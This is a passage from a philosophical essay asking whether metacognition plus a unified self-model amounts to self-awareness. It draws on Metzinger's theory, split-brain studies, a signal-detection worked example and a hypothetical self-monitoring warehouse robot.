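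Requiring a past and a future would also defeat the purpose of finding a form of self-awareness that doesn't depend on them. An infant who waits 12 seconds and then points to a box has to remember where the toy is, but needn't remember that she was the one who saw it. The requirement could even exclude some adults, since someone with severe amnesia might have hardly any sense of her own past and still realise that she doesn't know the answer to a question. A defender could shorten the period to a few seconds, but then a log of the robot's last few readings would meet the requirement.

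### A model that guides action as "me"

Suppose a woman in a shop notices on a security screen that somebody's handbag is open. She may look around for the owner. When she realises she is looking at herself, she reaches for her own bag. She already had an accurate description of herself, but she didn't act on it as a description of herself until she recognised who it was about.

The robot needs the same link. If the fleet's table shows that unit 7 is blocking an aisle, unit 7 must connect that entry with its own wheels. One line of code can do this, so if a first-person representation is just one that controls the right body, it is as easy to build as the other kinds of self-model.

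Metzinger's theory adds the condition that the self-model be what he calls transparent, meaning that the system using it can't recognise it as a model. People seem to themselves simply to be themselves, here and now, rather than to be looking at a representation. Metzinger concludes that there are no selves, only organisms that mistake the content of their self-models for a self. He suggests that transparency evolved partly because it stops a system from modelling itself modelling itself, and so on without end.

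Transparency doesn't exclude the robot. Its table contains no entry identifying the table as a model, so the robot can't recognise it as one. But Metzinger thinks a transparent self-model produces the experience of being someone only in a system that meets the other conditions for consciousness. For example, the system must experience its contents as present, and they must be available to many of its processes as part of one model of the world. If the robot fails these conditions, it isn't self-aware. But the defender then needs a criterion for consciousness, and Herzog and colleagues' small networks are a problem for many such criteria.

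The bodily version of this idea includes more infants and animals. Metzinger and the neuroscientist Olaf Blanke call the simplest form of self-consciousness "minimal phenomenal selfhood." They originally described it as identifying with one's body as a whole, being located in space and time, and having a perspective on the world. *Minimal self-models and the free energy principle* similarly traces minimal selfhood to the experience of a unified body in its surroundings. None of this requires language or concepts of mind, and Metzinger suggests that many animals and most human infants may have a transparent self-model and never think about themselves.

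However, a creature can feel located in its body without monitoring its memory. Metzinger distinguishes this basic sense of self from representing oneself as controlling one's body, attention or thoughts, and from representing oneself as something that can know things. Only the last, the "knowing self", is clearly connected with a macaque's decision to decline a memory test. This knowing self is less demanding than it sounds, because Metzinger thinks representing oneself as controlling one's attention is enough for it.

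Whether macaques have a knowing self depends on whether they represent themselves as not remembering, and Perner doubts that they do. Li, Shi and colleagues (2025) require more in *AI Awareness*. They say a self-aware individual should at least combine information from its senses, body and thinking into a coherent identity, and know that its body, actions and memories belong to it. They add that many animals can respond to their inner states but may be unable to represent themselves as distinct entities.

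### Split-brain patients

Even in humans, it's unclear whether there is always one model of the whole system. Surgeons have treated severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres between the brain's two hemispheres. Each hemisphere mainly processes the opposite side of the visual field and controls the opposite hand, and the left hemisphere usually controls speech. In the classic experiments, patients said they had seen nothing when an object appeared on their left, yet picked it out with their left hand. *Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020) describes a patient called Joe, who drew a cowboy hat with his left hand after the word "Texas" appeared on his left, but could not explain why.

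If each hemisphere has its own self-model, neither represents the whole patient. A criterion that requires a single model of the whole system would then deny self-awareness to a patient who says she isn't sure what she saw, which is very hard to believe. A defender could reply that there are two subjects, each with a unified self-model. But the defense is circular if it uses the number of subjects to decide how many models there should be and the number of models to count the subjects.

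Researchers also disagree about whether these patients have two conscious minds. In 2017, Yair Pinto's group reported in *Split brain* that patients could detect and locate things throughout the visual field, whether they answered with either hand or in words. The researchers treated patients' reports of high confidence as a sign of conscious perception, and even on high-confidence trials, the way patients responded made no difference. *The Split-Brain phenomenon revisited* (2017) proposes that the patient is one conscious agent with two streams of information that don't combine. De Haan and colleagues compare this with watching a film whose sound is out of sync with the picture.

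The 2017 experiment involved only two patients (Oxford University Press, 2017), and its results can be explained in other ways. Some information may cross through deeper parts of the brain that surgeons leave intact. Each hemisphere may have some control over both arms. Or one hemisphere may pass information to the other through small movements of the eyes or face. In that case, the patient could have two self-models and still behave as one person.

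De Haan and colleagues, who include researchers on both sides, conclude that the evidence is not yet enough to settle the question. The patients seem socially ordinary and say they feel the same as before the operation, which suggests one mind. But most of them can't tell whether two shapes match when one is on the left and the other on the right.

The review suggests a further test, in which the patient chooses one of four options by imagining a different thing for each option. Researchers would read the choice from each hemisphere separately. If the hemispheres chose independently and at random, they would agree in about one in four trials. Agreement much above that would suggest a single decision, although two hemispheres with the same history might also agree because they have the same preferences.

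Newer studies show that the hemispheres can keep working together with very little connection between them. In *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, Bekir, Hopf and colleagues tested a patient in whom surgeons had spared only the splenium, the rear part of the corpus callosum. He performed as if the whole structure were intact on tasks involving vision, touch, space and language, while patients with complete cuts showed the classic deficits. A brain-imaging study, *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*, found that a few fibres at the back were enough to keep the hemispheres' activity integrated.

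A conference abstract from the Cognitive Neuroscience Society reports that after a complete cut of the corpus callosum, most of the usual links between the hemispheres' activity disappeared, but some networks for sensation and movement still seemed integrated in patients whose behaviour showed a disconnection. A measure of unity based on brain activity could therefore give a different result from one based on behaviour.

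### How unified a self-model has to be

A criterion based on unity needs to specify how much integration is enough. If only a few monitors have to share a store, the robot qualifies. If all of a system's monitors must feed one model, split-brain patients may not qualify, and perhaps no one does, since people often correct errors without any other process receiving information about them. Some animals might also fail because of their anatomy. *How to Live in the Moment* reports the suggestion that some animals are "natural" split-brains, along with Walter Veit's argument that unity at a time isn't necessary for consciousness. Both the split-brain evidence and its interpretation are contested.

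There could be a standard between these, but it is hard to see what would determine it. De Haan and colleagues mention the possibility that two agents share some experiences and not others, and even that a split brain contains something like one and a half first-person perspectives. If unity comes in degrees, a defender needs to explain why the amount in a macaque is enough.

She could borrow a standard for what counts as one mind from a theory of consciousness, but the theories disagree. Integrated information theory implies that a split brain contains two conscious agents, because each hemisphere is much more integrated than the two are together. According to recurrent processing theory, information doesn't have to be integrated to belong to one mind. A complete cut between the hemispheres could therefore leave one subject or two, depending on the theory.

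Bodily selfhood has a similar problem. In experiments on "full-body illusions", people come to identify with an avatar's body. Metzinger reports the philosopher Adrian Alsmith's objection that they may identify only with the parts the experimenters stimulate, since there is no measure of how far the effect spreads. Metzinger replies that there may be no fact about whether someone identifies with the whole body or only parts. If so, the phrase "the system as a whole" is unclear even when applied to humans.

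The defender's best answer may be to define unity by action. A creature with one body can't go left and right at once, so it has to combine the results of its monitors before it moves. Metzinger notes that in every conscious system we know of, the sensory and motor systems belong to the body of a single organism. By this standard, macaques and infants are unified, and so is a split-brain patient who walks across a room. But the robot is unified too, because it has only one set of wheels.

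She could also accept the robot. It is less absurd to attribute minimal self-awareness to a robot that plans around its own faults than to a box with a lamp. But this is still self-awareness only in the thin sense, not the sense that made Natua's behaviour exciting.

### Questions put to a self-model

Even with a good account of unity, the defender would still have to explain what self-monitoring has to do with it. O'Neill, Lagnado and Fleming (2025) offer a connection in *Metacognition as modal cognition*. They propose that people judge their own cognition by consulting an approximate model of it and considering what would happen in other circumstances. For example, someone who reports that no light flashed can ask whether she would have seen a flash if there had been one. O'Neill and colleagues sort such questions into three kinds, using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's hierarchy of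 causal reasoning.

In their example, a person has to say whether a faint stimulus appeared. The signal in her senses averages 1 when the stimulus is present and −1 when it is absent, with random noise with a standard deviation of 1. She says "present" if the signal is above zero. Suppose that on one trial nothing appears, the signal is −2.5, and she correctly says "absent".

- *Association: what does my signal tell me about the stimulus?* If the stimulus is present half the time, a signal of −2.5 means that it is absent with a probability of about 99 per cent.
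- *Intervention: what would I do if someone made the stimulus appear?* On a new trial, the signal would be above zero about 84 per cent of the time, so she would probably say "present".
- *Counterfactual: would I have noticed the stimulus on this trial if it had been there?* Since it was almost certainly absent, the noise was −1.5. With the stimulus, the signal would have been 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so she would still have said "absent". In the unlikely case that it was there all along, she missed it. Either way, the answer is no.

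In this case, the first two questions use the same probabilities, but those probabilities can differ when something else affects both the stimulus and the person's report. If a click usually accompanies the light, a person who reports the light correctly may be relying on the click. To find out how well she sees, she has to ask what she would report if someone switched on the light without the click.

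The counterfactual question is different because it keeps the noise from the actual trial. Someone who is generally good at noticing the stimulus may still have had no chance of noticing it this time. Oddly, the person in the example can be more certain that the stimulus was absent when she was less likely to have noticed it. With a signal of −0.5, she should have been only about 73 per cent sure that it was absent, but she would also have had a 73 per cent chance of noticing it if it had been there. With a signal of −2.5, she should be almost certain that it was absent, although she would have missed it.

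O'Neill and colleagues say that existing computational accounts of metacognition define it by association, for example as the probability that a decision is correct. But some evidence suggests that people use the other kinds of question. On one account, confidence depends on whether a person would make the same choice again, which is a question about intervention. In another recent model, people decide that something is absent by asking whether they would have perceived it if it had been there, which is a counterfactual question.

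If a criterion required counterfactual questions, the thermometer device would fail, because it calculates only the probability that its answer is right. But an engineer could easily give a light detector the ability to ask such questions. The detector would need the average signals and the size of the noise, and it could find the answer by subtracting one average and adding the other. The opt-out experiments don't require macaques or infants to ask such questions, because an association between a weak memory and a likely error is enough, so the requirement would leave their status in doubt.

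O'Neill and colleagues don't present their proposal as a criterion for self-awareness, and the self-model in it needn't represent a single subject. It models how some mechanism turns inputs into outputs, so a model of how one's own vision works would qualify. A person could have one such model for vision and another for memory, with no connection between them.

### Whether unity does all the work

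The objection to the whole approach is that it abandons the original idea that metacognition is a modest form of self-awareness. On this reply, a system that monitors itself is self-aware if and only if it has a unified self-model, so the model seems to be what makes the system self-aware.

Some of Metzinger's evidence supports this objection. He describes dreams in which people have no body and seem to be only a point in space, yet keep a stable sense of self. He also argues that philosophers underestimate how badly people reason when they dream. A dreamer can apparently have a stable sense of self while being a poor judge of her own thinking, although the evidence depends on what people report after waking.

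Metzinger's theory also separates selfhood from uncertainty. In his view, parts of the human self-model are opaque, meaning that people can recognise them as representations. Someone who trusts a friend may feel that she simply knows he is reliable. When he lets her down, she realises that her trust was a representation, and a mistaken one. In opaque experience, people know something while knowing that they may be wrong, which is close to what psychologists mean by metacognition. But Metzinger thinks the sense of being someone comes from the transparent part, which people don't recognise as a representation. He predicts that this sense would disappear if the whole self-model became opaque.

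One answer is that metacognition unifies a mind. *How to Analyze (Intentional) Consciousness in Terms of Meta-Belief and Temporal Awareness* uses beliefs about one's own mental states to analyze what makes two simultaneous experiences belong to the same consciousness. If they belong together because one such belief can cover both, then metacognition unifies them and the objection fails. However, this kind of metacognition seems to require concepts of mental states, so it probably excludes macaques and young infants.

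The same work discusses the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a student who is running out of time in a physics exam and temporarily separates his brain hemispheres so that each can try a different solution. Each half could be unsure of its own solution without knowing anything about the other's. This fits the idea that metacognition unifies each stream of thought, but it shows that monitoring doesn't need a model of the whole person.

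A better answer is that awareness of one's own mind requires both metacognition and a unified self-model. An infant who feels located in her body but never monitors her memory is aware of herself only as a body. If she did monitor her memory, and the results became part of the same self-model, she would be aware of herself as someone who doesn't know where a toy is. On this account, metacognition provides the part of the self-model that concerns the mind.

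This answers the charge that monitoring contributes nothing, but it weakens the animal experiments as evidence of self-awareness. An opt-out task tests for monitoring, but not for the self-model that is supposed to turn monitoring into self-awareness. To show that Natua was aware of himself as unsure, an experimenter would also need evidence that the results of his monitoring became part of a model he used for other purposes. The warehouse robot does use what it learns about its scanner in this way.
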